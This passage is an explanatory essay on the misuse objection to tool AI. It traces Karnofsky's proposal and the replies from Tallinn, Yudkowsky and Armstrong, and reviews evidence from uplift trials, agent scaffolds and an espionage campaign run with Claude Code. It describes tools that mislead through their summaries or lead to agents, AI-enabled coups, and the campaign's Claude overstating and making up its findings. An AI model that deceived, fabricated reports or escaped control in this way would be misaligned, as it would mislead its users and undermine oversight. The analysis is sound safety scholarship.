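# The misuse objection to tool AI: how the danger shifts to the people who use it

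## What tool AI is, and what the objection says

Tool AI is a proposal for building very capable artificial intelligence that never acts on its own. The system works out answers or plans and displays them, and people decide what to do next. An agent chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out itself. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term, according to *Tool AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the web forum that hosted most of the early debate. He had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across nearly all intellectual tasks.

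People who raise the misuse objection argue that tool AI shifts the danger to its users instead of removing it. A would-be dictator can ask a tool for a plan to take power. A careless user can follow a plan without understanding it, and anyone can connect the tool to a program that carries out its plans. Misuse here means harm that comes from what the user wants or neglects while the system works as designed. The user is whoever decides what the system is for. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals that neither its makers nor its users intended. Karnofsky introduced tool AI in an essay as an answer to misalignment.

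### The 2012 proposal

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In Karnofsky's summary, the institute argued that somebody may build an AGI within 20 to 100 years, that the AGI will probably try to maximise a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes), and that it will be too powerful for humans to stop. The institute concluded that everything depends on giving the AGI a "Friendly" utility function, one that roughly matches what humans want.

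Karnofsky thought this plan was itself extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design and found no fault, he put the chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI's above 90 percent. The programmers might have the wrong values in mind, specify the right ones incorrectly, or give the machine a flawed model of the world, and they would learn of the mistake only after switching it on.

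His alternative was to build AGI the way programmers had built Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again, or ignore the answer. Nothing in the program depends on the driver's taking the advice, so it has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky generalised the example into two short lists of instructions, where P is the quantity to maximise and D is the data the program already has:

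| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action A would maximise P, given D | Calculate which action A would maximise P, given D |
| Step 2 | Summarise the calculation for the user: what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, which other actions score well | Execute A |

A tool and an agent both start by calculating what to do, so a tool can be just as intelligent as an agent. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, ran as an agent when it spoke its answers on air, but it could just as easily display its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky believed that nearly all software can run either way, and that AGI could too if its programmers could separate calculating an action from executing it.

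Karnofsky had already sketched the design in a few lines of code in a May 2011 email to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the whole exchange in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. The sketched program turns the user's request into a scoring function. It then runs through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, scores that outcome, and keeps the action with the highest score. The last line reports that action through an interface that breaks the plan into parts and displays predictions for different times. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function would have to do anything that existing people and computers could not.

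The sketch has a variable named "utility_function", but this is consistent with his insistence that no utility function drives a tool. The function comes from the user's request, and the program uses it to rank options but never acts to raise the score. This also means that a tool's only goal is the one its user types in, which is the basis of the misuse objection.

Karnofsky also considered ways a tool might end up taking actions. Gathering new data is a kind of action, so a tool would treat its data as fixed, though it might run a short list of safe queries. It would recommend what other data to collect and leave the collecting to people. Its makers could also use it to improve its own code, in a process that stops after a set number of rounds and produces another tool.

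### Tools and oracles

An oracle AI also only answers questions, so it is easy to confuse with a tool AI. Karnofsky himself called his idea "Oracle AI" during the 2011 phone call, and two weeks later he still described his Google Maps AGI as a form of oracle. By 2012 he wanted to distinguish tool AI from oracle AI.

In the discussions Karnofsky had read, an oracle was an AI with a utility function, and its makers hoped to contain it in a "box" with no access to the world. Another version has a utility function that favors helpful answers, which Karnofsky guessed would be about as hard to write as a Friendly one. A tool in his sense has no motivations. It may misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to display its results in a deliberately deceptive way.

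Karnofsky hoped tool AI would remove the danger of a system with its own goals deceiving or overriding people. He also expected it to let researchers inspect the tool's reasoning and test a proposed utility function by experiment before putting it into an agent. Safety would then come from trial and correction, whereas the institute wanted a theory that was right the first time.

All of this relies on the person who reads the output to notice when the tool displays a terrible plan and reject it. Karnofsky gives good reasons why the tool would not sabotage that check, but he says much less about a reader who likes such a plan.

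### From the 2011 emails to Yudkowsky's reply

The misuse objection is older than the essay. Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and exchanged emails from 12 May to 24 June. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Within a week of the call, Tallinn had pointed out that a trivial "master program" could turn a tool AI into an agent, Karnofsky had written that a human user worried him more, and Tallinn had noted "rough agreement" that the design was unsafe because the risk of misuse was too high.

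They continued to disagree about whether the institute's research would still matter and how likely the whole scenario was. Tallinn's final estimate was below 10 percent, and probably below 1 percent once he weighed further evidence. He was estimating the chance that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI.

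Karnofsky's essay appeared on LessWrong on 11 May 2012 and drew more than 1,200 comments. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft. He thought the part on tools was one of the objections that were wrong but that the institute had never clearly answered in writing. Some commenters focused on the user: one concluded that an AGI in tool mode is no safer than the person using it, and others argued over what a "crazy dictator" could do with one.

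In a longer reply on 16 May, *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) imagined asking an AI to prevent human suffering. An agent might kill everyone, whereas a tool would list that option alongside curing all diseases, and "we would pick the second one". Armstrong doubted that we could tell the two apart. A real plan would read more like a long series of emails, payments and computer commands, so anyone judging it would depend on the tool's summary. If the programmers defined a good summary poorly, the tool could present a plan to kill all humans as a plan to cure them. He concluded that a tool was slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much", and that it made more sense to study oracles.

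Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered on 12 June in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012). In the first of four connected points, he argued that a safe tool and a safe agent need much the same internal machinery, such as a model of the world and a way of locating the user within it, so the same kind of specialist would have to build either one.

His second and longest point was that tools have hidden dangers. Written as mathematics, the harmless-sounding instruction "Describe the consequences to the user" becomes something like "increase the correspondence between the user's belief about relevant consequences and reality", and a program can do that by changing reality to match the belief. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the machine replies that death is certain and near.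 The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Karnofsky's sketch also has the program examine every possible action, which no real planner can do. Google Maps, for example, does not check every route. A planner that searches by shortcuts returns a plan that depends on those shortcuts as well as on the request. People may also be unable to check the program's report. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence, people may have no way to verify for themselves that it will produce the predicted protein.

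Yudkowsky's third point was that tool AI was not an obvious enough solution for the institute to be blamed for neglecting it. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, had not proposed it. Most software also acts without waiting for approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking, and high-frequency trading programs place orders in microseconds, because human advice is often not worth the trouble of getting it. He ended by arguing that the world needs full-time specialists to judge which AI designs are safe.

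None of the four points concerns a malicious user. The patient in the example wants to get well, and the harm comes from a gap between what the patient wants and what the program computes. That gap is a form of misalignment, which tool AI was supposed to avoid. The misuse objection doesn't depend on such a gap. It is strongest if Yudkowsky was wrong and the tool does exactly what Karnofsky promised, because a malicious user would also want a faithful, well-explained plan. But Yudkowsky's remark about the cost of human advice supports the objection, because it gives people a motive to let the system act without them.

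Karnofsky's answer in the comments shows the gap in his proposal. He described a tool version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. The program would compute the best policy, print it in readable form, and answer questions about its effects, but it would contain no code for carrying the policy out. The operators would adjust the program and run it again if the policy looked destructive, or implement the policy by other means if it looked safe and desirable. They would automate more only after many such rounds.

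Yudkowsky objected that AIXI can pursue goals only about its own sensory input, and that nobody could tell what its internal models referred to. Even if this serious technical problem were solved, the procedure would protect the world only if the operators rejected destructive policies and tried again.

### The argument in five premises

In the essay itself, Karnofsky mentioned this danger only in brackets, saying that tools "(while dangerous)" are much safer than agents. He discussed people who might release an agent in a race for power, and recommended security measures against them, but not people who might do harm with the tool as it stood. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from catastrophic tools* includes a later passage, from 2016, in which he warned more explicitly that AI could speed the development of enormously powerful technologies and, in the wrong hands, serve authoritarians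 and terrorists, with potential damage he called "nearly limitless".

No single participant in the 2011 and 2012 debate set out the whole objection, but together they described two ways a tool AI could lead to catastrophe. A user can do the damage with a tool that never acts, or somebody can turn the tool into an agent and bring back the dangers Karnofsky wanted to avoid. Neither contradicts his claim that tools are safer than agents, because a tool could be much safer than an agent and still be dangerous enough for a catastrophe. The objection only challenges the view that withholding agency is enough to make AI safe.

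1. A capable tool greatly increases what its user can bring about. Its whole value lies in finding plans that the user could not have found alone.
2. It does so whatever the user's goal. The user supplies P, and neither of Karnofsky's lists includes a step that checks what P is. A rule for refusing harmful requests would be an addition to the design.
3. Some users will be malicious or careless.
4. People can turn a tool that produces good plans into an agent, either by replacing the step that reports with one that executes or by attaching a program that does the executing.
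5. Some people will do this, because it brings speed or power. Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that agents will also be more intelligent and more economically valuable than tools, which would add an ordinary commercial motive.

Therefore, withholding agency from an AI does not by itself remove the risk of catastrophe.

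## Whether a tool is only as safe as its user

Karnofsky accepted most of the first three premises, which concern the tool's power and its user's intentions, a year before he published his essay.

### Karnofsky's condition

In the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, Karnofsky conceded on 13 May 2011, three days after the phone call, that a bare version of his tool would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. This version would only predict what an action would lead to and print the prediction. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about somebody attaching it to a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of a program that pursues a pointless goal at everyone's expense. Two days later, when he explained the comparison with Google Maps, he gave "become powerful" as a sample goal for the user to type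 in.

Tallinn agreed that somebody could use such a system to take over the world. He added that the person might accidentally destroy the world while trying, through a bug in the controlling program or an ambiguous question. On 17 May he described the risk as "some bug or malice", which already covers both the malicious and the careless users of the third premise.

On 18 May, Karnofsky said the system would be dangerous if its user were greedy or malicious. He thought it would be safe if the user had good intentions, and in particular was willing to let other people impose checks and balances.

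He conceded the danger readily, and doing so helped his case against the Singularity Institute. A malicious user would ignore research on Friendly AI, so the research could do nothing about that user. Tallinn accepted that it would probably not help much once the world had reached that point, but he thought it could help beforehand by making it more likely that somebody would build a Friendly AI first.

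Karnofsky's email of 26 May makes the condition look harder to meet. He expected that a tool could easily be intelligent enough to create all-powerful weapons and cure every disease without being able to improve its own general intelligence. Its owner could then use it to take control before anyone else had one. He wrote, "The first reckless and unethical person to turn theirs on probably wins". Such an owner would not want to let the AI loose, so it would stay a tool. In June he imagined himself as the owner and guessed that a week's lead would be plenty.

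If a week is enough for a user to gain the means to end oversight, other people would have to set up the checks before anybody switched the tool on. The user's willingness to be overseen is a weak safeguard, since a user who agreed to oversight could be able to end it a week later. Karnofsky's condition is plausible for a user whom other people can still restrain, but he also expected the tool to make its user very hard to restrain.

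Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, raised the same problem for oracles in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's summary, Bostrom noted that people might misuse an oracle even if it works as intended. He also thought the safest kind of AI was less obvious than it seems, partly because some kinds make everything depend on a single human.

Clay Farris Naff, a science writer who read the summary, argued that people like Stalin are far from rare and that institutions usually hold them back. He saw this as a reason to give an AI some autonomy, such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command. Another reader suggested requiring several people to act together, as in a nuclear launch, but then asked how anyone would know that all of them were honest.

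### A dictator with a tool

Commenters on the 2012 essay disagreed about how much the user's own weaknesses would limit the damage. One concluded that an AGI in tool mode is no safer than its user. If so, tool mode is safer than agent mode only if the agent is less trustworthy than whoever ends up with the tool. Another commenter asked for a proof and guessed that an AGI was potentially much more dangerous than a person, because we have had a long time to study people and none to study AGI.

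Another reply, on the substance of the objection, was that a person with a dangerous tool still thinks slowly, eventually dies and cannot rewrite their own mind. Even if the tool gave a "crazy dictator" the best strategy for taking over the world, an assassin could still kill him, and his plan would unfold slowly enough for his victims to notice and react.

The answer was that such a dictator would have unusually good plans to prevent his assassination. These plans would also be simpler, because he would need fewer advisers and managers whose loyalty he could not count on. A medical system might also lengthen his life.

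The commenter who had made the original claim then argued that, in general, a tool lacks only an agent's ability to choose goals. On this view, if we assume that an agent could improve itself without limit for its own ends, we should assume that the matching tool could do the same for its user's ends. The commenter granted one difference. Other people might take the tool from the dictator and use it for something else, and the dictator might not think to have it guard against that.

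Both sides have a point, and they are describing tools of different strength. If a tool could make up for all of its user's weaknesses, only the user's goals would matter, and "no safer than the person using it" would be right. A weaker tool leaves the user with some limits, and those limits protect everyone else. The argument that victims will notice and react is more convincing for a military campaign than for a weapon nobody sees coming, and Karnofsky had weapons in mind.

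Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss disloyal helpers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, such as soldiers who obey and officials who keep the state running. Those people can refuse, which has been a check on would-be dictators. Advanced AI could remove that check by doing their work.

But much of that work requires taking action. A tool in Karnofsky's sense could replace a strategist, an intelligence analyst or a weapons designer, but it could not guard a parliament building or run a ministry. Its owner would still need people or AI agents for that. So the commenter was right that a tool reduces the need for advisers, but a dictator with only a tool still depends on many people who could turn against him.

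### Users who mean well

*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a forum post by johnswentworth, describes a catastrophe without a malicious inventor. Somebody asks a future language model to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that fits in a garage. The generator works, the user shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But the user never thought to ask whether anyone could easily turn the design into a bomb, and the model would have answered yes. In time other people work this out, and then anybody can build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

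Karnofsky's condition does not cover this case, because the user has good intentions. His procedure of looking at the plan, adjusting the settings and asking again does not help either, since the user sees nothing to adjust. Nobody can take the plans back once they are public.

johnswentworth compared tool AI to a table saw, which is safe if and only if the operator uses it safely. That is usually fine for a saw, because people can see what it might do to a hand. But people want powerful AI for problems too complicated for them to work out alone, and those are the problems whose dangers they are likely to miss.

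A defender of tool AI can reasonably reply that the model in the scenario answers only the question it gets, whereas Karnofsky's tool also summarises what a plan would probably lead to. If the tool predicts well, its predictions should include the bombs. But the summary might still omit them, because a new source of power has countless consequences and a readable summary leaves out nearly all of them. To pick the right ones, the program needs a good model of what its user would mind, which brings back Armstrong's worry that a tool's safety depends on how well its programmers define a good summary.

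One reader of *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* proposed that the system keep talking with the user until the user clearly understood and approved of the consequences for society. That would shift some of the responsibility from users to designers, as johnswentworth wanted, since designers need to ask the right questions only once and users need to ask them every time. He told a story about an aircraft that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear until somebody fixed the problem with a little rubber wheel on one lever.

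Another reader thought nobody claims that tool AI is inherently safe, any more than a knife is. The usual case for tool AI is only that a tool would not work against the people using it. This reader also expected accidents to keep getting rarer, as they have for centuries, while people learn how they happen and build better tools to prevent them.

The first part of this reply seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the scenario. The second part works for accidents small enough to learn from, but a design for a garage warhead would spread before anyone had the chance to learn from it.

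### How the number of users matters

If safety depends on the user, it also depends on how many users there are. Suppose that each person who holds a tool has a small chance p of causing a disaster with it, through malice or neglect, and that these chances are independent. With n holders, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The following figures use invented values of p:

| Holders | Each has a 0.1% chance | Each has a 0.01% chance |
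|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |

In the first column, 999 out of every 1,000 holders would never cause a disaster, yet with 1,000 holders a disaster is more likely than not. To bring that risk back to 1 percent, each holder would have to be about a hundred times safer. This is why the third premise requires only "some users" to be malicious or careless, and why limits on access matter so much to the debate.

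Independence is a strong assumption, and it can fail in either direction. If the first owner can stop everyone else, as Karnofsky expected, the risk depends mostly on who comes first, and a well-meaning first owner could keep the later chances from adding up. In the fusion scenario, by contrast, one holder publishes a design that anyone on earth can use, including people who never had access to the AI. A comment in that discussion pointed out that restricting the AI to a small, trusted group is necessary but not enough, because the group could overlook the same question.

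### What AI has added to its users' power so far

A 2022 experiment came close to testing the second premise literally. Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a model designed to find new medicines and used it to find toxic molecules. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article on AI and biological weapons, reports that running drug-discovery AI in reverse generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. In Karnofsky's terms, the researchers changed P, the quantity to maximise, and the program optimised for the new goal as readily as for the old one. It was also a tool in his sense, because it produced only a list of designs, and someone would still have had to make the molecules.

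It is harder to establish whether AI helps people with that practical part. Researchers have tested this in biology with controlled trials in which some participants use AI and others have only the internet.

The largest gains come from work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people without biology training and tested them on questions and exercises relevant to biological security. Of these novices, 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program, while the other 10 came from subjects such as English and philosophy. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and sometimes did better than experts.

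In the laboratory the effect nearly disappeared. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests, so the classifiers cannot explain the result. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent) finished the core tasks, a difference well within chance.

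The AI group tended to get further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might also have made success somewhat less likely. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

At least some of the protection against misuse in 2025 came from the weakness of the tool. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the study participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, so Rodriguez and colleagues think later trials could find a larger effect. Their analysis complicates one reading of the two studies, that a tool can supply knowledge but not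 practical skill, so its user's own limits still protect everyone else. That reading would support the commenter who thought a person with a dangerous tool is still just a person.

Other trials also suggest that the model matters. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates human studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In a 2024 trial with 30 experts, Anthropic found no significant benefit from its Claude 3 model. A later trial measured a 1.70-fold gain with Claude Sonnet 4 and a 2.53-fold gain with the stronger Claude Opus 4. The trials differ in their tasks and participants, so their results don't form a single trend, but there is no reason in them to think that the 2025 laboratory result will last.

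Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because people with training have less to learn before they become dangerous. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, calls for new trial designs to measure what AI adds for experts. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether randomised trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effects.

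So the first premise has good support for tasks that consist of knowing and planning, but weak support so far for tasks that take practical skill. But the objection is about much stronger tools than these. If a tool could design decisive weapons for its owner, as Karnofsky expected his could, the premise would be true almost by definition.

The third premise is harder to measure because intentions are hard to observe. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that the company blocked the chats voluntarily and that no legal guardrails protect against such use. It is unclear from these cases what the scientists intended. MIT Technology Review reports that Anthropic has also acknowledged that users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens, though quite a few scientists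 think current safeguards are sufficient. Such requests are not attacks, but the argument requires only a very small share of users to be malicious if the total number of users is large enough.

### Obedient agents

People can also misuse an agent that does exactly what they tell it to do. The dictator gets the same strategy as before, along with a system that carries it out without the hesitation a soldier or an official might show. The well-meaning inventor gets the same generator, and the agent may publish the plans before anyone has read them. Given the same user and goal, the agent is at least as dangerous as the tool, and usually more dangerous because it leaves the user less to do.

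The misuse objection therefore does not refute Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer than agents. It would do so only if the agent were more trustworthy than the user, like the AI that Naff wanted, which would refuse a genocidal command. Karnofsky thought that trying to build an agent with values that good was too dangerous, and designers might also be able to make a tool that refuses such commands.

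## Whether a tool can be turned into an agent

If an agent is usually more dangerous than a tool used by the same people, it matters how much work it takes to turn a tool into an agent. Tallinn thought it would take almost none, because a "trivial" master program would be enough. His example, in the 2011 exchange that he and Karnofsky published, was a program that repeatedly queries the tool for data packets that would reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere if sent over the internet, and then sends them.

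### The master program

Cut down to its essentials, Karnofsky's design looks like this:

```
goal = read_request(user)
best = find_best_action(goal, data)
report(best)
```

Tallinn's master program puts the same search inside a loop:

```
goal = read_request(user)
repeat until goal is met:
    best = find_best_action(goal, data)
    execute(best)
    data = data + results
```

The search is the only difficult part, and it is the same in the tool and the agent. The agent's loop replaces `report` with `execute` and then repeats. It also adds new data, which Karnofsky's tool never does by itself. Tallinn's emails do not spell out the step that adds data, but without a record of what its earlier packets had done, the program would keep sending the same ones.

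Suppose a user wants a vegetarian pizza for under $20 by seven o'clock. The tool recommends the restaurant on the corner. The user phones, learns that the oven is broken and asks the tool again. The master program gets the same recommendation, fills in the restaurant's order form, receives the message about the oven, adds it to the data and repeats the search. The best action is now to order from a chain across town, where the pizza costs $18 for customers who take out a monthly membership. The program takes out the membership, the order goes through and the loop ends. A user reading the tool's plan could have noticed the membership before ordering.

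Karnofsky's first response was that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless the owner hooks the car up to it, which he thought was neither easy nor tempting. On 25 May Tallinn asked him whether adding a main loop would be "rather trivial", and he answered, "Probably though not definitely." He accepted that somebody could write the loop but doubted how much it could achieve, since a program that only sends packets of data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied person. He knew the usual answer, that humans worked out how to kill elephants and a smarter machine would work out how to overpower humans, and he thought it was probably right too.

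His doubt is reasonable, because the step is harder than it looks in the pseudocode. `report` only has to produce a plan that a person can read, but `execute` needs instructions that a machine can run. An online order is easy to put in that form. A plan to win over the head of the army is much harder, and the program would need people to act for it, though it might be able to hire some. Schneier and Sanders (2023) suggested in *Nervous About ChatGPT?* that a language model with the right connections could delegate a task to a worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Even so, the loop works best for jobs already done on a computer.

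### When the plan itself produces an agent

A tool could also lead to an agent without any master program, most simply if the user asked it to design one. Tallinn argued in June 2011 that a tool that programs better than any human team could program another AGI, and that software teams are always looking for programming talent. Karnofsky replied that people were unlikely to use a tool this way if it was unsafe, and that a tool capable of it would already be useful enough without it. His reply is about what people would choose to do, so it leaves open the possibility that they could build an agent this way.

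In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong described a less obvious way to turn a tool into an agent. Somebody asks the tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources, such as money, energy and social power. The AI is itself one of those resources, and may be more useful than all the others. So for almost any goal, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the smarter the AI, the better this plan becomes. This step need not be explicit in the plan. The plan could be long and complicated and turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or copy the tool's software into an agent's design. It could also lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which would make the tool an agent indirectly.

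The argument works without the motive that the title suggests, as long as the search includes such plans and scores them highly. One reader objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not create an agent that goes on making them, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop does not restrict what the plan contains. The same reader pointed out that Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells.

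Google Maps can only choose among routes, though, so it is a poor guide to how a tool that plans in general would behave. Karnofsky's sketch has a fixed list of possible actions, and the tool's makers could leave "run this software as an agent" off the list. It would be much harder to leave off every long plan that has the same effect. A defender of Armstrong's argument said that it certainly held in a toy example and that the real question was how far it generalised, which still seems right. A person still has to carry the plan out. A malicious user gains little from such a plan, being able to write the loop that turns the tool into an agent anyway, but a careless user might build an agent without realising it.

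### The first scaffolds

Language models let people try the master program. A model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 takes in text and produces text, so on its own it is close to a passive tool. Schneier and Sanders noted that the models of 2023 could recommend pizza toppings, but most could not order the pizza, and they had not been designed specifically to operate other software.

Programmers started connecting language models to other software almost at once. Toran Richards released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out, and Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI three days later. Both are scaffolds, meaning ordinary software that gives a model a goal, carries out its outputs and returns the results to it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, remarked in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that Auto-GPT seemed to have caught on before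 it worked.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, measured how badly such agents worked. They built four, using GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In each, the scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of the kinds of action it can take. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This is Tallinn's loop, except that the model writes the next action directly instead of scoring a list of candidates.

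Each agent attempted 12 tasks, and only 9 of the 48 attempts succeeded. The successes were simple jobs, such as finding a password in a set of files or making a phone call through an online service. The agents often wrote plausible plans but couldn't cope when something went wrong. One agent had to look up the number of valid votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election, but it didn't scroll far enough down the page and decided to wait until the results were out. When the same agent had to count the dogs in a picture, it decided to train its own image-recognition model on a dataset that did not exist.

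One of the tasks was to write a new language-model agent, which is a small version of asking a tool to design an agent. All four agents failed at it. One gave advice on how to write the new agent instead of writing it, which is roughly what Karnofsky wanted a tool to do, and then got stuck repeating itself.

Kinniment and colleagues expected that further training could make the same models much better agents, even if the training had some other purpose. They had already seen a hint of this with GPT-4. The released version, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than an early version without that training.

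### How much comes from the loop

Agents have improved greatly since then, mostly without needing a more elaborate loop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gives results for mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of Python, on a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. It fixed 52.8 percent of the faults with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8 percent with the later Claude Opus 4.5. A much more elaborate scaffold using Opus 4.5 fixed 77.6 percent.

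A newer model may be better for many reasons besides training to act. *Orchard* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of that training. Its developers started with a model that fixed 22.0 percent of the faults it was given when run in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. They trained it on examples and then by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), after which it fixed 67.5 percent in the same scaffold. Changing the scaffold had little effect by comparison. After the first stage of training, the model scored 64.3 percent in mini-SWE-agent and 62.1 percent in a richer scaffold.

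The nearest thing to a test of Tallinn's claim on a passive tool comes from *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026). The researchers gave small models a code-writing task in two ways, either asking for the answer directly or running the model in a scaffold for up to ten steps:

| Model | Score when asked directly | Score in the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
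| 7 billion parameters, no agent training | 52.92 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, trained as an agent | 5.85 | 24.51 |
| 32 billion parameters, no agent training | 64.07 | 8.59 |

The untrained 7-billion-parameter model was a fairly good tool but useless as an agent. Training made it a passable agent but, oddly, ruined it as a tool. Ten steps may have been too few, since a larger model with agent training reached 63.51 with 75 steps, and the researchers did not test the untrained models with that many. Much more capable models might also act well without special training. But adding the loop made these models perform worse.

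*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) also provides evidence in favour of training. A 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning beat the much stronger GPT-4o, run with different scaffolds, on 9 of 12 machine-learning tasks.

Other results suggest that the scaffold matters far more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68 to 34 percent when testers moved it from one scaffold to another. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) estimates that scaffolds account for a spread of 37.6 percentage points on a public leaderboard and models for 47.9, though the better teams may simply have built the better scaffolds. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found in 2026 that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did.

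Part of the explanation is that some scaffolds cost more to run than others. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold could change the amount of text a model processed per solved task up to 40-fold, while success rates for the same model stayed within 8 points of each other. The rest is probably that a badly matched scaffold can make a good model perform badly. That is a serious problem for anyone comparing models, but the fourth premise only requires that somebody can find a scaffold that works, and simple scaffolds often work.

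METR, the evaluation group that ran the 2023 tests, checked this with newer models in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which compared the length of tasks that agents could complete in different scaffolds. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, did no better with Opus 4.5 than a plain loop that acts, looks at the result and repeats. It came out ahead in 50.7 percent of resampled comparisons. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3 percent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 percent and the task 32 percent.

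So the loop was as easy to write as Tallinn said, and competence came later, largely from training. This doesn't refute him, because he was talking about a predictor at or above human level, which would by assumption choose the next action excellently, and GPT-4 in 2023 was not at that level. "Trivial" is a fair description if the model is smart enough. One contributor to the discussion of *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* stated the same condition after reducing the master program to a single prompt, "continue pursuing goal X using tools Y".

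For weaker tools, the difference between writing a loop and training a model to act matters. Anyone who can send a model questions and read its answers can put a loop around it, but training it to act requires access to its parameters or a developer willing to do the training. If a company offered only a passive model, some people who wanted to build an agent would therefore end up with a poor one, at least until the model became good enough to act well without that training.

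### An espionage campaign

People have since used a model as an agent to do serious harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

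Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group's own software divided the operation into smaller tasks, passed them to Claude and used the results to decide what to request next. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. The operators could not trust Claude's results without checking them, because it often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. Some of the passwords and other credentials it reported did not work.

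The group's software closely resembles a master program, but Claude Code was already an agent, and the model inside it had been trained to act. The case is therefore weak evidence about what somebody could do with a purely passive tool. It is stronger evidence about the human check that Karnofsky relied on. People reviewed the AI's findings and decided whether to go ahead, much as he recommended, but this did not protect the victims because the reviewers were the attackers.

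### Whether an agent built around a predictor is safer

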